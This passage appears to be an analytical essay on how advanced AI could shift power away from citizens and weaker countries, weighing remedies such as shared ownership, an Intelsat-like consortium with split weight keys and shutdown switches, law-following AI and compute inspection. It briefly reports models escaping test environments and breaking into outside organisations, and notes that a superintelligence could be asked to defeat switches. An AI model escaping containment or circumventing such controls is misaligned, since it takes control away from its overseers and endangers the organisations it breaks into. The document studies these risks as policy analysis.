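Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state's wells may run dry, so it has some reason to develop other industries, and it still needs people to run its army and ministries. AI would not run out and could also do those jobs. Competition between countries could also discourage generosity, since a state that spent its AI revenue on a basic income might fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

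Some groups would gain. Drago and Laine think landlords and energy companies could earn more than ever, because AI needs land and electricity, while a chain of cafés would close as its customers lost their incomes. An interest group's influence would then depend much more on what it owned than on what its members could do.

### Influence drains away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also without trying, because both depend on human work. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of American output for a century, and household spending makes up about 70%, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people.

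Every step away from this arrangement could look sensible. A minister asks AI for advice on a new law because the advice is good, and later lets AI draft the law because it works faster. After some years the laws are so complicated that members of parliament need AI to explain them. Elections still take place, and each AI system may do exactly what its user asks. But voters and politicians have less and less influence over what the government decides.

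Culture could change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues observe that an ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear along with them. If AI systems could spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could do people much more harm and still survive.

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, a common proposal for replacing lost wages, may leave citizens with even less power. People who used to finance the state would live on its payments at a time when it needed them less. If officials could stop the payments whenever they liked, citizens would be, in Pettit's terms, dependent on their goodwill. A court-enforced right to the money would protect citizens better, as long as officials continued to obey the courts.

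The three accounts differ in who gains and in what AI must be able to do.

| Account | Who gains power | Does anyone have to plan it? | What AI has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coups | A small group | Yes | Obey the plotters and replace or defeat those who might resist |
| The intelligence curse | Governments, and the owners of AI, land and energy | No | Replace most paid work |
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly no human being | No | Replace people in the economy, government and culture |

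A coup could also come after a population had lost its economic weight. People would then be less able to resist it, since a general strike would no longer stop anything important.

None of the accounts includes a reliable probability. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions through AGI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped when AI could do half of all office work, employers and governments would still need people for the other half.

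### Is oil a good guide?

Economists disagree about the resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Other researchers do find such an effect, mainly in the period since the 1970s. Causation may also run the other way, because a badly governed country attracts few other industries and so remains dependent on oil.

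Even dictatorships with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea still had 109 infant deaths per thousand in 2010, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. Oman's sultan was fighting a serious rebellion in the 1970s and had good reason to win people over.

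Drago and Laine don't find Oman's example very reassuring, because a ruler who funds public services out of fear of rebellion can stop once the fear is gone, and because AI might detect a rebellion before it began. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, since Oman's rebellion was over by the late 1970s and its public services kept improving for decades. The second is more serious, because AI might let a ruler watch everyone, which no oil state has ever been able to do.

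Norway avoided the resource curse through good government. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it invested the income in a national fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

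Norway also complicates a warning sign that Drago and Laine propose. They would see the curse taking hold if government revenues came to resemble those of oil states. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, yet its citizens have not lost control of the state. But the government still needs Norwegians to pay most of the remaining 70%, serve in the army and run the oil platforms. Norway is good evidence that institutions can survive when a government needs its people somewhat less, but there is no example yet of a government that hardly needs them at all.

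### Can rights outlast bargaining power?

People can keep a right after the reason they won it has gone. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Similarly, governments spend a great deal on pensioners, who no longer work, largely because pensioners vote in high numbers.

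Economic concessions have been less durable. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments taxed the wealthy heavily when they were asking millions of men to fight. The top US income tax rate was 94% at the end of the Second World War and is 37% today. It fell for other reasons too, but it is plausible that economic concessions are easier to reverse than constitutional rights, because a legislature can cut a tax or a benefit in any budget, while changing a constitutional right takes broad agreement.

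The people in these cases had lost one kind of leverage but kept others. An 18-year-old in 1975 no longer faced conscription but still worked and paid taxes, and most pensioners have children who work. Someone who had only a vote would depend on the people who count the votes and enforce the result.

Drago and Laine accept that institutions are slow to change, but argue that technology changes them in the long run. For example, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons and chariots, and power became concentrated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, after which power spread and inequality fell. McInnes and colleagues (2024), whose work Drago and Laine draw on here, think that competition forces states to make such changes, because states that keep a less effective form of organisation lose to their rivals. Such a change might take generations,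 which would give citizens time to defend their rights, but they would have less time if AI progressed much faster.

### Do owners still need customers?

A company that sells shoes needs people to buy them, so its owners would suffer if everyone else became poor. This common reply to these arguments applies less to companies that supply one another. For example, a power company could supply a data centre that designs mining robots, and the robots could dig up copper for more power stations. The owners of such businesses could direct the output towards whatever they wanted, perhaps weapons or a settlement on Mars, without selling anything to the public.

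People could live well in such an economy and still lose influence over it. Suppose output grew tenfold while household spending fell from 70% to 20% of output. Households would consume nearly three times as much as before, but four-fifths of the economy would serve other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford food and housing, even though the economy is very rich.

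Broad ownership of AI companies could keep people needed as customers. If AI took over most work but every household held a large stake in these companies, profits would replace wages and businesses would still compete for households' money. The richest tenth of American households now own most shares, so ownership would have to become much more widely spread. That change would be easier to make while workers could still strike for it.

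### What has happened at work so far

In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. Their first study, a year earlier, had estimated a relative fall of 13%.

The pattern fits the "pyramid replacement" that Drago and Laine forecast in April 2025. They expected companies to stop hiring beginners first, because this causes less trouble than dismissing people, and then to replace increasingly senior staff as AI improved. A gap among young workers is only the first stage of that process, and it could have other causes.

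Openings for American software developers began to fall in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates were rising, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in tax law had made software development more expensive. The Stanford group compared workers of different ages inside the same companies, which rules out causes that affect everyone in a company equally. But a company that is short of money often stops hiring beginners while keeping its experienced staff, with or without AI.

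Evidence from Denmark is another reason for caution. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or working hours. Their data ended in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could work alone for hours, so the result may no longer hold.

In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If the model is right, workers could be doing well until quite late, and might see no reason to use their bargaining power before they lost it.

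Staff at AI companies have begun to use the power that comes from being needed. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter on the speed of AI development. People still direct research at these companies, even where AI has made it much faster, so employers cannot easily ignore their researchers.

Signing a letter is a fairly weak way for AI companies' staff to use their power, because they give up less than they would by resigning. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back in charge within five days. The threat worked because the company would have been worth little without them. It also strengthened a chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him, so staff leverage does not always restrain a company's leaders. The better these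 employees do their jobs, the sooner AI may be able to replace them.

### Restraint at home and abroad

A government that needs its citizens less may also be freer to use force against other countries. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that people who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. More than 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam, and the draft helped turn the public against the war. A government that fought with robots and paid for them by taxing AI companies would ask much less of its voters, so it might meet much less opposition.

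Other countries could lose some protection as a result. If Winter-Levy is right that fear of public opposition helped restrain American leaders during their nuclear monopoly, then American voters gave the Soviet Union some protection, even though the Soviets had no influence over them. That protection would have been weaker if President Truman had not needed the voters' support.

Public opinion does not always favour peace, and many dictators never attack anyone. Weeks found that dictatorships in which senior civilians can remove the leader are about as cautious as democracies, while those with a single unchecked ruler start more conflicts. Her finding suggests that a coup that used AI to make generals and ministers unnecessary could also endanger neighbouring countries.

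Rivalry between states can also weaken citizens' power at home. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand more of their defence and administration to AI for fear of falling behind other governments that do. A democratic government might therefore come to depend less on its own people without wanting to.

Citizens of weaker countries could also lose influence if their ruler rented AI from a superpower to run the police and the tax office. The ruler would need fewer local supporters and would depend on the supplier instead. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied aid from rich countries between 1960 and 2001 and found that leaders who relied on few supporters to stay in power were more likely to trade policy changes for it. A superpower could probably buy such a ruler's cooperation cheaply, because the ruler would have to pay only a few people at home to accept it.

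## What could protect the weaker parties besides goodwill?

Allies, suppliers, workers and customers have some protection today because stronger parties need them. Superior AI could end that need, so one test of any proposed protection is whether it would still hold afterwards. Suppose the US government promises Dutch hospitals permanent access to an American model in return for ASML's chipmaking machines. If American factories later make equally good machines, only goodwill would keep the US government to its promise. A copy of the model on a computer in Rotterdam would pass the test because the US government could not withdraw it, although the copy would slowly become outdated.

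### Why strong states have tied their own hands

Powerful countries have accepted limits on their power before. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry examined the settlements that followed great wars. In 1945 the United States had the atomic bomb and roughly half the world's manufacturing. It could have dictated terms to Western Europe, but it set up institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and later NATO, where weaker countries had a regular say. In return, these countries accepted American leadership and did not ally against it.

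Ikenberry regards this restraint as a sensible investment by a leading state. The last column of the table applies the main motives he gives for it to a country with a lasting lead in AI.

| Motive for self-restraint | In 1945 | With lasting superiority in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules made at the peak of power may outlast it | Europe and Japan would recover sooner or later | Disappears if the leader expects to stay ahead |
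| Willing partners need less policing | Coercing Western Europe would have taken a huge army | Shrinks if machines do the policing |
| Partners can help against a rival | The United States wanted allies against the Soviet Union | Disappears if the leader can defeat any rival alone |

The first motive holds as long as the leading state doubts that its lead will last, and American leaders now have reason to doubt it. Another possible motive is domestic. A president who might lose the next election could accept foreign checks to prevent any successor from controlling superintelligence alone.

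Other scholars doubt that institutions restrain a powerful state when it badly wants something. Randall Schweller made this objection to Ikenberry in 2001, and some cases support it. In August 1971, for example, President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, breaking a promise at the centre of the post-war monetary system. NATO is better evidence for Ikenberry, since it has outlived the Soviet Union by more than thirty years. But the United States still gained bases and markets from its European allies, so NATO does not show how a leading state would behave if it needed nothing from others.

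### Shares in the developers

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. In its main example, one American company sells three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone can buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common safety framework. A single foreign country might own up to 20% of the company. The US government could still block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

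Bostrom expects property rights to hold up better than a new body designed for AGI, because courts and investors have long relied on them. Many influential Americans would own shares in the same company as foreign investors, and would resist a seizure that might threaten their own property. A rival government with a stake in the company would also have a little less reason to race against or sabotage it.

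Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a nationalised American project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates that it is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If every American had an equal stake in a national project, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, giving a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Both figures are extremely high. A Bangladeshi farmer without savings would own nothing in either case, unless her government or a charity bought shares for her.

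The main danger to foreign shareholders is the host government. Bostrom thinks an AGI company could be more exposed to seizure than an arms manufacturer, because it would make enormous profits, employ few people and perhaps be blamed for mass unemployment. The government could also take foreigners' shares while sparing its own citizens. During the First World War, the United States seized the American business of the German company Bayer and auctioned it in 1918, without threatening American shareholders in other companies. Owning shares in a company also gives no right to use its products. The state investment funds of Qatar and Singapore had bought shares in Anthropic by 2025, but their citizens lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 like everyone else.

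Bostrom would therefore spread the company's data centres across several countries, which could seize them if the US government broke its word. President Trump, however, said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

Bostrom replies to such objections that foreigners would have even less under the realistic alternatives. He describes the present situation as an imperfect version of his model and holds the proposal only tentatively. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November brought the industry closer to that model. Foreign shareholders would keep their dividends as long as American courts protected them, but their shares would do little to protect their countries from American military AI.

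### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

Communications satellites once raised a similar problem, because the United States could build and launch them and its allies could not. In 1964 it helped found Intelsat, a consortium whose members jointly owned the satellites, and took a share of about 61%. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposed project on Intelsat. Nine governments would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide everyday matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the values it learns, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. Any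 four of the eight smaller founders could therefore block them.

These voting rules would mean little if the United States could take the model and leave, so Forethought proposes two physical safeguards. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down.

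Dividing control this way could greatly reduce the risk of tyranny. Suppose each of the nine governments had a 10% chance of turning authoritarian, independently of the others. A purely American project would have a 10% chance of falling under such a government, but the chance that at least six of the nine turned authoritarian would be about 1 in 16,000. The real chance would be higher, because authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another.

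The great advantage of split keys and switches is that they could work even if the United States no longer needed Dutch machines. However, a model has to be decrypted to run, so soldiers who entered a data centre while the model was running might copy it before anyone reacted. Even if the switches worked, American engineers would know how to build another model, so the smaller founders might gain only months. If the project had already produced superintelligence, whoever controlled it could also ask it how to defeat the switches.

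Intelsat's history is less encouraging than it looks, because the United States needed its partners as much in 1973 as in 1964. A telephone satellite is of little use unless someone abroad builds a station to receive the call. AGI, by contrast, does not inherently require foreign partners. Forethought wants a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, so the allies might be negotiating just when the United States needed them least. They would be safer if the original rules stayed in force until everyone agreed on new ones.

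Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a combined 10% of the equity. Half of that equity would be divided equally among the countries and half in proportion to population. Indonesia, with about 285 million people, would own roughly 0.2% of the project, although it produces more than 1% of world output.

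Forethought lists slow decisions, weaker security and a dangerous concentration of power among the drawbacks. The author expects many details to be wrong but wants a plan ready in case political opinion suddenly changes. The United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips.

### A partnership without the superpowers

Middle powers could instead build a model that no superpower controls, which they could keep using whatever Washington decided. In *Access is Not Safety* (August 2026), Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argued for a partnership of mid-sized economies that pool computing power, energy, researchers and data. Sweden, for example, could offer low-carbon electricity and technical talent.

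The two researchers also want such a partnership for safety reasons. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into outside organisations. A member of the partnership could influence how the developer trains its models and how fast it moves on to stronger ones, which a country that only rents a model cannot do. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that joint ownership would not by itself make the developers careful.

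A partnership would rely on distributed training, in which data centres in several countries train one model together. This would help Europe because no single European site has enough power for the largest training runs. But the newest techniques are unproven at that scale. Europe also has only about a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States, and distributed training would not increase that amount.

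A model well behind the frontier would still protect hospitals better than it would protect armies. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, suggests building small coalitions around complementary skills, so that each member has something the others need. This mutual dependence could keep a coalition together, but it would not prevent a superpower with better AI from replacing all the members.

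### Guaranteed access and a share of the income

A strong party could promise weaker ones the use of its AI or some of the money the AI earns. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which an AI company would commit in advance to giving away part of any profits that reached a significant share of world output. Such a promise costs the company almost nothing when it signs, because profits on that scale are unlikely and the company may expect them to go to someone else.

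For the same reason, the promise is hardest to enforce when it finally matters. A company with profits equal to a tenth of world output could hire the best lawyers in every country, or persuade its government to change the law. Its government might also want the money. The recipients would be safer if they received assets early and kept them at home. A country that used a small yearly payment to buy power stations and chips would still own them after the payments stopped.

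A customer would be safer with a copy of each new model on its own computers than with a service that the supplier can suspend. But each copy would give thieves another chance to steal the model, and the supplier would lose control over how the customer used it. The supplier would therefore probably offer copies only of models that it no longer considered dangerous.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

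A leader who no longer needs soldiers, allies or taxpayers would still need the AI. If that AI refused to help with a coup, it could do part of what the KGB's Alpha unit did in 1991, when it refused to storm the Russian parliament building. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions even when their users order them. Developers would have to train the refusal into the model, test it with realistic orders and keep anyone from retraining the model alone.

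This would protect citizens better than foreigners. Spying on another country usually breaks that country's law but not the spy's own, so an American model that followed only American law might help steal Indonesian secrets. Delaney's idea of an AI that refuses to overthrow foreign governments would partly fill this gap. The rule would have to be precise enough to distinguish a coup from ordinary support for an opposition party.

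A determined government could also change the law or the AI. A parliament controlled by one party might legalise mass surveillance, and a law-following model would then assist with it. Engineers with access to a model's weights can often remove its refusals with modest retraining. Several institutions could guard against this by holding separate keys to the retraining process, and outside auditors could check that the running model is the one they tested. Foreign governments would need access to these checks too, or they would have to rely on the leading state's description of its own AI.

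Armed forces will dislike AI that can refuse orders, since the Pentagon told the court in the Anthropic case that a model's refusal during an operation could get soldiers killed. An AI that refuses too readily could also substitute its own judgement for an elected government's. Limiting refusals to a short list of extreme acts, such as firing on a parliament, would reduce both problems but would not prevent milder abuses of power.

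### Preventing a decisive lead

The protections above are meant to bind a party that is already far ahead. Governments could also agree to slow AI development before anyone gains such a lead, so that stronger parties still need weaker ones. Each government would need a way to check that the others were complying.

In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might do this. AI chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of its data and settings. Inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check whether the logged data and settings produced the next saved version from the previous one. They would also track chips from the factory onwards, since a developer could hide a training run on chips the inspectors did not know about. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers supplied about a third of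 China's computing power, which suggests that tracking chips would be difficult.

A fixed limit on computing power would also become weaker every year. If algorithms kept improving as fast as they have since 2019, the compute needed for the same result would fall by a factor of about 2.5 each year. After five years, a legal training run could match one that would take about a hundred times as much compute today. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly or restrict research as well.

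Inspectors must also find a violation before it becomes decisive. If they discovered a secret project after three months, and the project needed a year to gain an overwhelming lead, other countries would have nine months to respond. If an intelligence explosion shortened that year to two months, inspectors would discover the project too late.

A shared limit on capability suits the follower better than the leader. If the United States and China both stopped at the same level, China would reach it about six and a half months after the United States, and the American lead in models would be gone. The US government might still agree if it feared losing control of AI more than losing its lead.

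Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators can warn the public but cannot stop a training run. The other two steps could limit how far one company or country gets ahead, but they are harder because each would have to trust its competitors. American companies that agreed to slow down together might also break competition law unless the government gave them permission.

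### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to any limit on its development. In late September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The two countries had already held a first exchange during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

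US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The most concrete part of the plan is a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. A likely case would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. California law already requires companies to report such incidents, but to the state, not the federal government.

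Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. The Czech site Volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account says AI should always remain under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower statement that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

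TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check it. One officer who approves a thousand targets in an hour might satisfy the rule, and so might a dictator who commands a robot army alone. The rule could still prevent some accidents, but it would protect a weaker country only if the people involved were able and willing to refuse to take part.

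The US and China kept competing throughout these talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. After his return, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most that the two countries can achieve under present relations. He thinks China is reluctant to accept limits because it is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

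Other countries are not part of the dialogue between the United States and China. An agreement between the two could spare other countries a war, or it could let both powers tighten their control over everyone else. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a wider pact on AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. He would need American and Chinese consent, and Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

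### A single world authority

If no country can trust another with superintelligence, a common authority might hold it for all of them. It could solve the commitment problem, because it would be strong enough to punish a state that broke its promises. It could also slow development whenever a model seemed unsafe, since no competitor would overtake it. Bertrand Russell made a similar argument about the atomic bomb in 1946, when he called for a world government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, though the world has so far avoided nuclear war without one.

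Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that a world government might also arise without anyone planning it. The first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions the AI ultimately follows, and would probably choose its own board. If an intelligence explosion then produced superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other states and prevent them from building their own. Other states would get power back only if the project chose to return it. *AGI and World Government* considers such a takeover least likely if the project is a private company, because its government could take control of the company first.

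A single authority is dangerous because everyone depends on it. Immanuel Kant feared that a universal monarchy would end in "soulless despotism". People who flee a tyranny today can find refuge in another country, and that country may help to defeat the tyrant. A world government with superintelligence would leave no outside power to shelter people or help them fight back, and it might be able to prevent any rebellion.

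In Pettit's terms, however, a single authority does not have to dominate the people under it. Citizens of a well-run state live under one government with one army, but courts and elections force that government to take account of them. A world authority would need similar checks, and they would have to work without outside help. The six-of-nine rule for using a model is a small example of such a check.

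Forethought also suggests a temporary constitution for a project that might become a world government, because people may understand the problem better later. It recommends fixing each member's share of the votes, since a country could otherwise gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. If two countries had 100 million voters each and one added 900 million digital voters, its share would rise from 50% to about 91%.

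The note proposes giving control to a coalition of democracies rather than to all countries. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while including the whole world would add only about another factor of ten. But that last step would give a say to more than seven billion people, who most need protection from the coalition.

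Forethought recommends giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Forethought does not explain what would make those assurances credible once the project could disarm everyone. Without some physical check that they controlled, these countries would be relying on goodwill.

### When generosity is cheap

Goodwill could be enough if the strong had to give up very little. Bostrom imagines that superintelligence opens up the resources of space and that one slightly generous person ends up owning 1,000 galaxies. If that person gave away 0.1%, the people alive today would share one galaxy, or around a dozen solar systems each, assuming about 100 billion stars and 8 billion people.

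The argument also works on Earth. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger and its owners gave away 1% of the output, everyone else would receive as much as the whole world produces today, about $14,000 a year for each person.

The record of foreign aid gives this idea some support. Rich countries accepted a United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in 1970, but only four of the main donors met it in 2024, and the average was about 0.33%. If the world economy were a hundred times larger, even that share would equal about a third of present world output. But aid can stop suddenly. The United States, long the largest donor, closed its main aid agency in 2025.

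Slight concern for others can also be outweighed by other slight preferences. Most people say they care about the welfare of farm animals, but billions of animals live in cramped sheds because this makes meat somewhat cheaper. An owner of superintelligence might value other people's lives a little, but using their land for data centres a little more. Land and energy prices would then rise as Kulveit and his colleagues warned, despite the abundance.

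Some things do not become more plentiful as an economy grows. Only one government can rule Taiwan, and only one country can be the most powerful. Bostrom calls the desire for such things positional and accepts that no amount of wealth can satisfy it for everyone. A generous superpower might give the Taiwanese every material comfort and still decide who governs them, leaving them rich but dependent on its goodwill.

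Whether generosity is enough also depends on how many people hold the wealth. If each owner had a 20% chance of being slightly generous, the chance that at least one was generous would rise from 20% with a single owner to about 89% with ten independent owners. But superintelligence could make it as easy to harm people as to help them. If each of the ten also had a 5% chance of bearing a lasting grudge against some group, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%, and that group would need some protection other than money.
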